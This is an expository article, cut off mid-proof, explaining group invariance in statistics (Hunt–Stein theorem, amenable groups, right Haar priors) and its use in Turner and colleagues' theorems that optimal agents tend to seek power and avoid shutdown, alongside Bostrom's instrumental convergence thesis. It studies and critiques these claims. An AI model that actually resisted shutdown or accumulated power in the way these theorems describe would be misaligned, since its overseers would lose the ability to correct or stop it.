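# Group invariance arguments as a way to predict what agents tend to do

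## What a group invariance argument is and why it is applied to agents

A group invariance argument is an argument from symmetry. If a problem looks the same after someone relabels its parts, its answer should change only in its labels. For instance, swapping the names "treatment 1" and "treatment 2" in a spreadsheet should not change which medicine a researcher judges to be better. Statisticians have used such arguments since the 1930s to choose good rules for drawing conclusions from data. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have also used them to predict what an artificial agent would do when nobody knows its goals. Their best-known conclusion is that, for most goals, an agent that pursues its goal perfectly would avoid shutdown and keep its options open.

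Statisticians developed invariance arguments about eighty years before the work on agents. Eaton and George (2021), in *Charles Stein and Invariance*, find early examples in Fisher and Hotelling but date the systematic treatment to two 1939 papers by E. J. G. Pitman on estimating and testing the location and scale of a distribution. That same year, Abraham Wald tried and failed to show that Pitman's procedure for location was minimax, meaning that no other rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss. Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein later studied the question for statistical tests. They proved that for suitable groups, some symmetric test does as well in the worst case as any other test, a result known as the Hunt–Stein theorem. Their manuscript went missing before publication, but the result survived because Stein had told it to Erich Lehmann, who discussed it in a 1950 paper. Alexander Turner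 and co-workers circulated a first version of their theorems about agents in 2019. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make seeking power usually the best course.

### Groups and orbits, with three boxes

Three labelled boxes can stand in a row in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each order has a move that produces it from ABC. One move leaves the row alone, three swap a pair of boxes, and two cycle all three. Doing any two of these moves in a row has the same effect as one of the six, and each move can be undone by one of the six. A collection of reversible changes with these properties is a *group*. This one is the group of all permutations of three things.

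A group *acts on a set* when each move sends every member of the set to some member of the set, consistently with how the moves combine. If box A holds 5, B holds 2 and C holds 0, we can write this as (5, 2, 0). The moves now shuffle the contents while the boxes stay in place, so swapping the contents of A and B turns (5, 2, 0) into (2, 5, 0). The *orbit* of a starting point is the set of everything the six moves can produce from it. The orbit of (5, 2, 0) has six members. The orbit of (5, 0, 0) has only three, since swapping two zeros changes nothing, and the orbit of (1, 1, 1) has one.

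The question "What is the largest number?" has the answer 5 for every member of the first orbit. This answer is *invariant*, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every move g. The question "Which box holds the largest number?" has the answer A for (5, 2, 0) and B for (2, 5, 0). This answer is *equivariant*, meaning that shuffling the numbers changes the answer by the same shuffle, or f(gx) = g f(x). Lehmann and Romano show in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, the standard textbook on the subject, that a function is invariant exactly when it is constant on each orbit. For permutations, this means the function can depend only on the sorted list of numbers.

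When all three boxes tie, as in (1, 1, 1), no deterministic rule that picks a single box can be equivariant, because every shuffle leaves the contents unchanged but some shuffles move the picked box. An equivariant rule must either return all three boxes or pick one at random with equal probability.

### What makes a decision problem symmetric

Statisticians apply the same vocabulary to decisions. In one of Lehmann and Romano's examples, an analyst has *n* measurements under each of two treatments and must decide whether the treatments are about equally good, the first is better, or the second is better. Swapping the treatment labels throughout leaves the formal problem unchanged. After the swap, a verdict of "about equal" should therefore stay the same, while "the first is better" should become "the second is better" and vice versa, because the conclusion shouldn't depend on which treatment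 was numbered first.

In general, a group leaves a decision problem invariant if it meets two conditions. First, each move g on the data corresponds to a move ḡ that sends possible states of the world to possible states of the world. Second, there is a matching move g* on decisions with L(ḡθ, g*d) = L(θ, d), where θ is the unknown state of the world, *d* is a decision and L(θ, *d*) is the loss it brings. This means that relabelling the world and the decision together changes no loss. A rule δ that turns data *x* into a decision respects the symmetry when δ(gx) = g*δ(x).

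Whether such a rule is invariant or only equivariant depends on the decision. An estimate of average height should be equivariant, so if the analyst converts the measurements from feet to inches, the estimate should be multiplied by twelve. A conclusion about which of two treatments has the higher average should be invariant when the analyst adds the same constant to every measurement in both groups, meaning that it should stay the same.

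The definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Invariance of a statistical procedure* also requires any prior information about the unknown state to be symmetric. This condition is easy to overlook in the textbook examples, but it matters a good deal for agents. An analyst who has good reason to think the first treatment is better cannot treat the labels as interchangeable. When all the conditions hold, an equivariant rule has the same expected loss at every point of an orbit, so the analyst doesn't need to know which point is the true one.

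### Agents, environments and goals

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of *states* (the situations the agent can be in), a set of *actions*, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each next state. A *reward function* R represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) gives a common variant in which the reward also depends on the action. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state.

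To compare policies, we need to add up rewards that arrive at different times. We do this by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total from any state. Real systems are rarely optimal, but assuming that they are makes the theory tractable.

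Symmetry carries over to this setting directly. Suppose that a maze has a left half and a right half that mirror each other, with the same rewards in matching places. Any route in one half has a mirror route in the other that earns just as much, so matching positions must be equally valuable. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result: if a group leaves both the rewards and the transitions unchanged, the optimal value is invariant and the optimal policy equivariant, V*(gs) = V*(s) and π*(gs) = gπ*(s). (On the mirror line itself left and right tie, and the tie needs the same treatment as the three equal boxes.)

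An engineer with such a maze knows the reward function and can see that it is symmetric. Someone trying to forecast the behaviour of a future AI system may know a fair amount about the environment, such as which actions are irreversible and what happens if the system is switched off, but very little about the reward function or whatever plays its part. The best they can do is spread their uncertainty over many candidate goals. A probability distribution that expresses this uncertainty before there is any evidence about the particular case is called a *prior*. Can the structure of the environment support a prediction without knowledge of the goal?

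### The instrumental convergence thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave an influential informal answer in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He then lists three ways to predict what an agent will do despite this. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they intended, we can predict its behavior from that goal. If it is a copy of a human mind and keeps that person's motives, we can predict its behavior from those motives. We can also look for things that would be useful to the agent whatever its goal.

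The last of these leads to the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can calculate more digits if it keeps running.

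He notes that the drawbacks of acquiring more resources may outweigh the benefits for an agent, particularly if its technology is poor or its rivals got to the resources first. He also cautions that even where the thesis holds, it does not make an agent's behaviour easy to foresee, since a very capable agent may find means that no human has thought of.

This argument is plausible but loose in two ways. First, an aim can be useful for a goal without being part of the best plan for that goal, because pursuing it may use up time or rule out something better. Second, a "wide range" of goals is not a proportion. There are infinitely many possible goals, so a wide range of them could still be a small share, or have no definite share until someone specifies how to measure it. The formal work tried to fix both problems by studying what optimal policies do and giving "most goals" an exact meaning.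 How far it succeeded is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish one.

### The three steps

A small environment shows the structure that the formal arguments share. An agent stands before two doors. The left door opens onto a passage to box A, and the right door opens onto an equally long passage to a choice between box B and box C. Once the agent enters a box, it stays there forever and receives that box's number as its reward at every step. Nothing else gives any reward. In the safety interpretation, A means being switched off, and B and C are two ways of staying on.

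Since both routes take the same time, discounting shrinks all three prospects by the same factor, and an optimal agent simply heads for the largest number. Here is the whole orbit of the reward function (5, 2, 0):

| Box A | Box B | Box C | Optimal door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | right |

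The argument begins by choosing a group of changes that leave the problem as it was. Here the group consists of the six permutations of the boxes' contents, which turn candidate goals into candidate goals and do not alter how the agent decides. They are not symmetries of the whole environment, because it has one box on the left and two on the right. In the comparison of treatments, the whole problem was symmetric and so called for a symmetric answer. Here the prediction comes from the mismatch between a symmetric pool of goals and an asymmetric environment.

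*Tracking the conclusion.* The next step is to work out how the agent's choice changes when the goal changes. If left is strictly best, A holds the largest number, and swapping the contents of A and B puts that number behind the right door. The swap turns different left-favouring goals into different right-favouring goals, because a second swap would restore each original goal. So right must be strictly best for at least as many members of the orbit as left is. This holds for any contents, not just 5, 2 and 0, and it still holds when there are ties. In the orbit of (5, 5, 0), right is strictly best once, left never, and the doors tie twice. In the table, right is best for four goals and left for two, and the difference comes from the two goals that put the 5 in box C.

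Predicting what the agent will do also requires a probability for each goal in the orbit. If all six goals are equally likely, the agent goes right with probability 2/3. A *permutation-invariant prior*, one that stays the same when outcomes are relabelled, guarantees that they are equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that when an agent's utility function is drawn from such a prior, and the prospects after one option are a relabelled copy of the prospects after another, the agent is equally likely to take either option. This result applies to the two doors if box C is bricked up.

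Statisticians mostly use group invariance without assigning probabilities to the members of an orbit, though Bayesians who derive their prior from the group are an exception. They want a rule for the analyst to follow, and a rule with the same expected loss all along an orbit is useful whichever member is the true one. A forecaster must assign probabilities to the members, because those probabilities are the quantity of interest.

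People usually justify equal weights by the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing known favours one of them. But with AI systems, people usually do know something that favours some possibilities over others. Suppose the designers of the agent at the two doors want it to accept being switched off, and they succeed nine times in ten in giving box A the largest number. The agent then goes left with probability 0.9, even though four of the six goals in the table favour going right.

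## How averaging over a group gives guarantees in statistics

An analyst who accepts only symmetric rules might miss a better asymmetric one. But the Hunt–Stein theorem guarantees, for suitable groups, that for any asymmetric rule there is a symmetric rule that does at least as well in the worst case. The proof works by averaging a rule over the group.

### Risk and the worst case

The *risk* of a rule δ at a state of the world θ is its expected loss there, R(θ, δ) = E_θ L(θ, δ(X)). Here X is the random data and E_θ is the average over the data that θ would produce. Because risk depends on θ, we often can't rank two rules: one is better for small θ and the other for large θ. Comparing worst cases settles the matter, and the *minimax risk* is the lowest worst-case risk that any rule can reach:

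M = inf_δ sup_θ R(θ, δ)

(We can read inf and sup as minimum and maximum, though they also cover limits that no single rule or state attains.) If we allow only the rules that respect the symmetry, we get the *invariant minimax risk* M_I. Statisticians usually say "invariant" here even when the rule is, strictly speaking, equivariant. Restricting the choice of rules can't lower the minimum, so M ≤ M_I, and we want to know when the two are equal.

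The simplest decision problem of this kind is a test. The *null hypothesis* is a set of states that the analyst retains unless there is good evidence against it, and the *alternatives* are another set of states. A test is a function φ(x) between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of rejecting the null given data x. For every state θ in the null, the chance of rejection E_θφ(X) must stay below a chosen level, often 5%. For states in the alternatives, this chance is the test's *power*, and the analyst wants its lowest value to be as high as possible.

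### Averaging a test over a finite group

Suppose that a group has N moves g₁, …, g_N, and that each sends null states to null states and alternatives to alternatives. Suppose also that if X comes from the state θ, then gX has the distribution that the state ḡθ would produce. Take any test φ, however lopsided, and define a new one:

ψ(x) = (1/N) [φ(g₁x) + … + φ(g_N x)]

To carry out this test, the analyst draws one of the N moves at random, applies it to the data and runs the old test on the result.

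The new test is invariant. If we replace x by hx for some move h, the terms become φ(g_i h x). As g_i runs through the group, g_i h also equals each move exactly once, so the terms are the same in a different order, and ψ(hx) = ψ(x).

Its power is also easy to find. Since gX behaves like data from ḡθ, the old test rejects the moved data with probability E_ḡθ φ(X). Averaging over the moves shows that the power of ψ at θ is the average of the old test's power over the orbit of θ. An average lies between the lowest and the highest of the numbers that go into it, so

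min_g E_ḡθ φ(X) ≤ E_θ ψ(X) ≤ max_g E_ḡθ φ(X).

This is the finite case of the Hunt–Stein inequality. If θ is in the null, so is its whole orbit, so the right-hand side is at most 5%. If θ is an alternative, the left-hand side is at least φ's lowest power over all alternatives. So ψ also has level 5%, and its worst-case power is at least as high as φ's. Since φ can be any test at that level, some invariant test does as well in the worst case as the best test.

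### An example with one measurement

Let X be a single measurement from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The null hypothesis is θ = 0, and the alternatives are θ = 2 and θ = −2. The group has two transformations, one that leaves X unchanged and one that flips its sign. Flipping the sign leaves the null unchanged and swaps the alternatives.

| Test at the 5% level | When the analyst rejects | Power at +2 | Power at −2 |
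|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | X is above 1.645 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| One-sided, averaged with its mirror image | X is above 1.645 or below −1.645, and a fair coin lands heads | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Two-sided | X is above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Averaging raises the worst-case power from almost zero to 0.32. Still, nobody would want to use the averaged test, because half the time a coin flip makes the analyst ignore a clear signal. It matters because it shows that the analyst can search only among invariant tests.

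An invariant test can depend only on |X|, the size of the measurement. A measurement of size x is e⁻² cosh(2x) times as probable under either alternative as under the null, and this ratio grows with x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about tests, the most powerful invariant test at the 5% level rejects where the ratio is highest, so it is the two-sided test, which rejects when |X| is large. Therefore no test at the 5% level, symmetric or not, has power above 0.52 at both +2 and −2. If one did, its average with its mirror image would be an invariant test more powerful than the two-sided test, which is impossible.

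### Why mixing works

The Hunt–Stein proof relies on the fact that the power of a mixture of tests is the average of the individual tests' powers, weighted as in the mixture. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) identifies this linearity as the core of the argument. It also proves a rough analogue of Hunt and Stein's theorem for tests that remain valid no matter when the analyst stops collecting data.

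Convexity, a weaker condition than linearity, is enough. A function is convex if its value at an average of points is never more than the average of its values at those points. *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (Orbanz, 2024) studies convex cost functions that a group leaves unchanged. Averaging any minimizer of such a function over the group gives a symmetric point that is also a minimizer. Machine learning researchers use the same "summation trick" to build equivariant neural networks.

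Without convexity, averaging over a group can fail badly, because a symmetric problem may have no symmetric best answer. For example, the function f(x) = (x² − 1)² doesn't change when x flips sign, and it reaches its minimum of 0 only at x = 1 and x = −1. The average of these two points is x = 0, where f is 1.

Statisticians avoid this trouble by allowing randomized rules. An analyst can build an equivariant rule from any rule δ by drawing a move g at random, applying it to the data, making the decision δ(gx), and then undoing the matching move on the decision. Relabelling the world and the decision together doesn't change the loss, so the risk of this procedure at θ is the average of R(ḡθ, δ) over the group, which can't exceed the worst-case risk of δ. For finite groups, then, M = M_I whatever the loss function, if randomized rules are allowed.

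### Infinite groups and amenability

Many symmetry groups in statistics are infinite. For example, moving the zero point of a scale adds the same constant to every measurement, and the constant can be any real number. To average over such a group, we need to weight its members in a way that favours none of them.

The natural candidate for averaging over a group is *Haar measure*, which gives each set B of moves a size that stays the same when every move in B is combined with one further move g. In some groups it matters on which side we add g, so there is a right Haar measure, with ν(Bg) = ν(B), and a left one. For rotations of a circle the two coincide and measure the angle, so the rotations between 10 and 30 degrees have the same measure as those between 50 and 70. The total is 360 degrees, and dividing by it gives a uniform probability distribution.

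Rotations form a compact group, and for compact groups the total is always finite, so the proof for finite groups carries over with an integral in place of the sum. Abrams, Ganzell and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Estimators for Threshold-Based Quality Measures*, give a short version of this argument for estimators, which they score by the worst-case chance of landing within a fixed distance of the truth. Starting from any estimator, they construct a family of symmetric ones whose average score is at least as high. At least one member must therefore do at least as well as the original, so the analyst doesn't need to randomize.

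For shifts of the real line, Haar measure is ordinary length, which has an infinite total, and no other measure gives a uniform probability distribution either. If we cut the line into intervals of length 1, shifts carry each interval onto every other, so a shift-invariant distribution would have to give them all the same probability. The total would then be zero if that probability is zero and infinite if it is positive, but it has to be 1.

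Hunt and Stein got around this by averaging over larger and larger parts of the group. For the real line, we can average over the shifts between −n and n and let n grow. None of these averages is exactly invariant, because a further shift by c moves the interval to [−n + c, n + c]. But the probability of any set of shifts changes by at most |c|/(2n), which is half a percentage point for c = 10 and n = 1,000. In general, the theorem requires a sequence of probability distributions ν_n on the group such that |ν_n(Bg) − ν_n(B)| tends to zero for every move g and every set B.

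Pure mathematicians had been studying the same property under the name amenability. A group is amenable if we can assign every bounded function on it an average value that stays the same when we shift the function. Bondar and Milnes (1981), in *Amenability*, showed that this is equivalent to Hunt and Stein's condition, at least for the locally compact groups that statisticians use.

An invariant average on the real line gives every bounded interval a weight of 0 but the whole line a weight of 1, so it is not a probability distribution in the usual sense. It also isn't unique. Bondar and Milnes describe a set of blocks separated by gaps, where each block or gap is enormously longer than everything before it. As n grows, the share of the window from −n to n that lies in the set keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so there is no single answer to what fraction of the line the set covers.

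This doesn't matter for the theorem, because any invariant average will work. If we average a test φ over the n-th window, we get a test ψ_n whose power at each θ lies between the lowest and the highest power of φ on the orbit. The tests ψ_n may not converge, but we can always choose a subsequence whose powers converge to those of some limiting test. The edge effects vanish in the limit, so the limiting test is invariant, except possibly for data that have probability zero. Orbanz notes that the proof does not in general determine which subsequence to use. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good invariant test exists, but doesn't show how to compute it.

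Bondar and Milnes also give a proof that needs no explicit averaging. It uses the set of all tests that keep the required level and whose power at each alternative is at least the lowest power φ has on that alternative's orbit. Mixing two tests in this set gives another test in the set, and so does moving one of them by the group. The set is also convex and, in a suitable sense, compact. When an amenable group acts on a set like this, it leaves at least one point fixed, so the set contains an invariant test.

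Amenable groups include finite groups, compact groups, all groups in which the order of moves makes no difference, and the group of shifts and rescalings of the line. The group of all invertible n × n matrices is not amenable when n is 2 or more, and Stein used it to construct cases where the best invariant rule is not minimax. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hunt-Stein theorem* wrongly treats the existence of a right Haar measure as sufficient for the theorem, but these matrix groups have one too.

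Eaton and George find it striking that the main assumption concerns the group and not the statistical model. If a group is amenable, the result holds for every testing problem with that symmetry, subject to some technical conditions. The assumption is also hard to weaken. Bondar and Milnes report that for every non-amenable group, Stephen Portnoy constructed a decision problem in which the general version of the theorem fails.

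Recent work applies the same averaging outside statistics. Orbanz studies the *orbitope* of a point, which is the smallest closed convex set that contains the point's orbit. If the group is amenable and the orbitope is compact, it contains a symmetric point that is at least as good as the original for minimizing any convex function that the group leaves unchanged. The Hunt–Stein theorem is one special case. Another is that if supply, demand and transport costs all share a symmetry, some cheapest shipping plan has that symmetry too. *Amenability, Optimal Transport and Abstract Ergodic Theorems* (2025) uses an invariant average to project a whole space of objects onto its symmetric members. *Optimization hierarchies for extremal geometry through complete positivity* (2026) averages over compact groups in the same way, and uses sequences of growing windows when the group is amenable but not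 compact.

### The best invariant rule and the right Haar prior

In the 1950s Peisakoff, Kudo and Kiefer extended Hunt and Stein's result from tests to estimates and other decisions. According to Eaton and George, all three proved that M = M_I under conditions on the size of the group that closely resemble Hunt and Stein's, together with conditions on the model and the loss.

Minimax rules are much easier to find when the search can be limited to invariant rules. If the group can carry any state of the world to any other, then all states lie in one orbit and each invariant rule has the same risk in every state. The analyst only needs to compare one risk value per rule.

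Suppose we want to estimate the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single measurement X, with squared error as the loss. An equivariant estimate must satisfy δ(x + c) = δ(x) + c, so it has the form δ(x) = x + b for some constant b. Its risk is 1 + b² at every θ, which is smallest when b = 0. The best equivariant estimate is therefore X itself, with risk 1, and by the general theorem no estimate, equivariant or not, has a worst-case risk below 1.

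Around 1965 Stein described a method that finds the best invariant rule whenever there is only one orbit. The analyst uses the right Haar measure as the prior for θ, computes the *posterior* (the distribution of θ given the data) with Bayes' theorem, and makes the decision with the lowest expected loss under that posterior. For shifts of the line, the right Haar prior is flat. After we observe x, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean x and variance 1, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is its mean, x.

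For *n* normally distributed measurements, the recipe gives their mean. For *n* waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 from an unknown starting point, it gives the shortest time minus 1/*n*. For squared error, the recipe reproduces the estimator that Pitman proposed in 1939, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pitman estimator* lists both results.

It may seem suspicious that a Bayesian calculation with a prior nobody believes should produce a rule with a worst-case guarantee. Maruyama and Strawderman (2018), in *A Gaussian sequence approach for proving minimaxity*, go through the proof, which comes down to a change of variable. For a single measurement with density f(x − θ), an equivariant estimate has the same risk at every θ:

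∫ L(δ(z)) f(z) dz

Now fix a number u, substitute z = u − θ and let θ vary. Because δ(u − θ) = δ(u) − θ, the integral becomes

∫ L(δ(u) − θ) f(u − θ) dθ

The first integral averages over data for a fixed parameter, and the second averages over parameters for fixed data. The second is also what a Bayesian with a flat prior would minimize after observing u. The two are equal because shifting the data has the same effect as shifting the parameter the other way. The proof doesn't require θ to be random.

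Maruyama and Strawderman then show that the estimate is minimax, using a sequence of ordinary priors that get wider and wider. In the single-measurement example, suppose θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation k. The lowest possible average risk is then k²/(k² + 1), which is 0.9 for k = 3 and about 0.99 for k = 10. A rule's worst-case risk can't be lower than its average risk under any prior, so it is at least k²/(k² + 1) for every k. Since this bound approaches 1 as k grows, every rule has a worst-case risk of at least 1. These priors are also only devices in the proof.

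The recipe requires the analyst to choose a group. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* notes Sun and Berger's concern that some problems have more than one candidate group, and the resulting right Haar priors can lead to different conclusions.

### Choosing a rule and forecasting a parameter

The Hunt–Stein theorem concerns the performance of a rule that the statistician chooses. It holds for each value of θ separately, so it would still be true if θ were +2 in every problem anyone studied. It does not imply that θ is equally likely to be anywhere on its orbit.

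In the earlier example, the two-sided test has power 0.52 at both alternatives, while the one-sided test has power 0.64 at +2 and almost none at −2. Suppose that the null is false and the analyst has reason to think that θ is +2 with probability p and −2 otherwise. If p is above about 0.81, the one-sided test is more likely to reject the null and is therefore better for this analyst, even though the two-sided test is still minimax.

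Statisticians sometimes do average over the alternatives. In *Invariant Tests Maximizing Average Power*, Spjøtvoll (1971) starts from the known result that if there is an invariant probability distribution over the alternatives, a test that is uniformly most powerful among invariant tests also has the highest average power under that distribution. He extends this to cases where the invariant measure has an infinite total. In the example, the result means that the two-sided test has the highest average power when +2 and −2 count equally. The equal weights are part of how the analyst compares tests, and may be unrelated to how often each value occurs.

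Suppose X is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The interval from X − 1.96 to X + 1.96 contains θ with probability 0.95 for every value of θ, and after any observation it also has posterior probability 0.95 under a flat prior. Eaton and George call this agreement "probability matching". An analyst can rely on the coverage guarantee without believing the prior. The prior would be an absurd forecast of θ, because if we approximate it by uniform distributions on wider and wider windows, the probability that θ lies between minus a million and a million tends to zero. Someone who knows that θ is between −1 and 1 can estimate it better with X/2, whose mean squared error is (1 + θ²)/4 and so at most 0.5 in that range, than with X, whose mean squared error is 1.

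There is no uniform probability distribution over shifts of the line. Orbanz's results explain why tests and probability distributions behave differently when averaged over these shifts. A test takes values between 0 and 1, so its averages over larger and larger windows of shifts have a limit that is also a test. Averaging a probability distribution over the same windows spreads it out until every bounded region has a probability close to zero, so the limit is not a probability distribution.

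Predicting an agent's behaviour is a case of forecasting a parameter, with the agent's unknown goal in place of θ. Suppose a forecaster has to guess which of the two doors the agent from the earlier example will choose, and wants the best worst-case chance of being correct. The best method is to toss a fair coin, which is correct half the time whatever the agent's goal is. Always guessing the right-hand door would fail every time for two of the six goals, so the coin toss is the minimax answer even though the other four goals favour that door.

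## Counting permuted reward functions to predict optimal agents

In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that touches the player ends the game. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce one moment of the game to three final outcomes. If the player goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that an agent playing the game gives death a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and always brings about the outcome with the highest utility. It goes left and dies. But there are six ways to assign these three numbers to the outcomes:

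| Utility function | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| u with death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| u with death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| u′ (u with cherry and apple swapped) | 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| u′ with death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| u′ with death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

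Staying alive is best in four of the six rows, as going right was in the two-door example. In that example, a single swap showed that right is best at least as often as left. Turner and Tadepalli use two swaps to get a stronger result. From any row where death is best, one swap makes the cherry best and the other makes the apple best. The swaps never produce the same survival row twice, so the orbit has at least two survival rows for every death row.

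This count is easy because the agent picks an outcome directly. In most environments, an agent passes through other states on the way, collects rewards at different times, and may never settle in one state. Turner and colleagues worked out conditions under which a similar count works in a finite MDP.

### Options as discounted visits

They illustrate their theory with an environment of eight states. From the start state, the agent can switch itself off or enter the left or right corridor. Switching off takes it to Off, a *terminal state*, meaning that the agent stays there whatever it does. The left corridor opens onto two states, L₁ and L₂, and the right corridor onto R₁ and R₂. On the right, the agent can stay in either state or cross to the other. On the left, it can stay in L₁ or cross to L₂, but from L₂ it has to return to L₁ at the next step. It can never go back to the start or stay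 in a corridor.

To compare what the agent can do from different states, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the visits it leads to. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from a state s lists, for every state, the expected number of visits, with a visit *t* steps ahead counting as γ^t:

f^{π,s}(γ) = Σ_t γ^t E[e_{s_t}]

Here s_t is the state at step *t*, and e_{s_t} is a list with a 1 for that state and 0 for all others. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in L₁ makes 10 discounted visits to L₁. One that starts in L₁ and alternates with L₂ makes about 5.26 visits to L₁ and 4.74 to L₂. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), so a policy can only divide that total among the states. The policy's value is the sum of each state's visits times its reward.

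The set F(s) contains every visit distribution the agent can produce from s, so it formally lists the agent's options there. Off has one option, L₁ has two (stay or alternate), and R₁ has three (stay, alternate, or cross to R₂ and stay there). Some options, such as alternating from R₁, are never uniquely best. If R₁ has the higher reward, staying there is better, and if R₂ does, crossing over and staying is better. Turner and colleagues call such options *dominated* and write F_nd(s) for the set of remaining options.

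### POWER

Turner and colleagues want a measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. Their starting point is the value of an optimal policy from s, averaged over a distribution D of reward functions. They make two changes. They subtract the reward at s itself, because the agent is already there and has no control over it, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

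POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value from s under the reward function R. The distribution D must be bounded, so that the average exists.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At Off, the agent receives the same reward r at every step, so the optimal value is r/(1 − γ). The subtraction and rescaling leave r, whose average is 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2.

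At R₁, the agent can spend every later step in whichever of R₁ and R₂ has the higher reward. Subtracting and rescaling leaves the larger of two uniform draws, which averages 2/3.

L₁ lies in between. Let *a* be the reward at L₁ and *b* the reward at L₂. Staying in L₁ contributes *a* after rescaling. Alternating contributes (b + γa)/(1 + γ), because the agent gets *b* only at every other step. The better of the two is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), and averaging gives

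POWER(L₁, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, and it falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. It is always greater than the value at Off, 1/2, and for positive γ it is less than the value at R₁, 2/3.

*Empowerment*, an older measure of control, is based on how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes *n* steps later. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about at that step. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose *n*. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as *n* grows. POWER, by contrast, converges as γ approaches 1.

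They also prove that POWER differs little between two states when an agent can move from either one to the other in a single step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, large gains and losses of POWER therefore come from moves that it can't quickly undo.

All these values depend on D. If D puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off has a POWER of 1 and R₁ has a POWER of 0. To claim that R₁ *tends* to have more POWER, Turner and colleagues need a statement that covers many distributions.

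### Copies, orbits and "most"

The first step is to compare sets of options that involve different states. An *involution* is a permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others in place. A set of options X *contains a copy* of another set X′ if some involution φ turns every option in X′ into an option in X. For example, let φ swap the two corridors, L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂. It turns "stay in L₁" into "stay in R₁", and "alternate between L₁ and L₂" into "alternate between R₁ and R₂". Both results are options at R₁, so F(R₁) contains a copy of F(L₁). F(R₁) also contains the option of crossing to R₂ and staying there, which has no counterpart on the left.

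The second ingredient is the orbit of a distribution D over reward functions. To permute D, we draw a reward function from it and then shuffle which state gets which reward. The orbit is the set of distributions we get by doing this with every permutation of the states. A single reward function, as in the Pac-Man table, is the special case where D has only one possible outcome. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, shuffling doesn't change D, so the orbit contains only D.

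Now let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two states. Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥_most f₂ when *every* distribution D in the class under study satisfies

#{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}

where # stands for the number of members. This is an *orbit-level tendency*. They compare it to a vote in which each member of the orbit votes for whichever quantity is larger and abstains if they are equal. The first quantity must never lose the vote, whichever orbit votes. Turner and Tadepalli later strengthened the definition by multiplying the right-hand side by a number *n*. The original definition is the case n = 1, and the Pac-Man example satisfies the version with n = 2.

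When a distribution is the only member of its orbit, the claim that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for most members of the orbit holds for the distribution itself. This is the case when rewards are independent and identically distributed, so a forecaster who believes they are can drop the word "most".

### Why the larger set never loses the vote

The proof uses a single swap. Suppose an involution φ maps a smaller set of options into a larger one. For a reward function R, let A(R) be the best value available in the smaller set and B(R) the best value in the larger set. Let φR be the reward function obtained by applying the swap φ to R.

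If we relabel the options and the rewards together, no value changes. So the smaller set is worth as much under R as its copy is under φR. The copy is part of the larger set, and having extra options can't lower the best available value. Therefore, for every R,

A(R) ≤ B(φR).

Since this holds for every reward function, we can also apply it to φR. Swapping twice brings back R, so

A(φR) ≤ B(R).

Now suppose that R favours the smaller set, so that A(R) > B(R). Putting the inequalities together gives

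A(φR) ≤ B(R) < A(R) ≤ B(φR).

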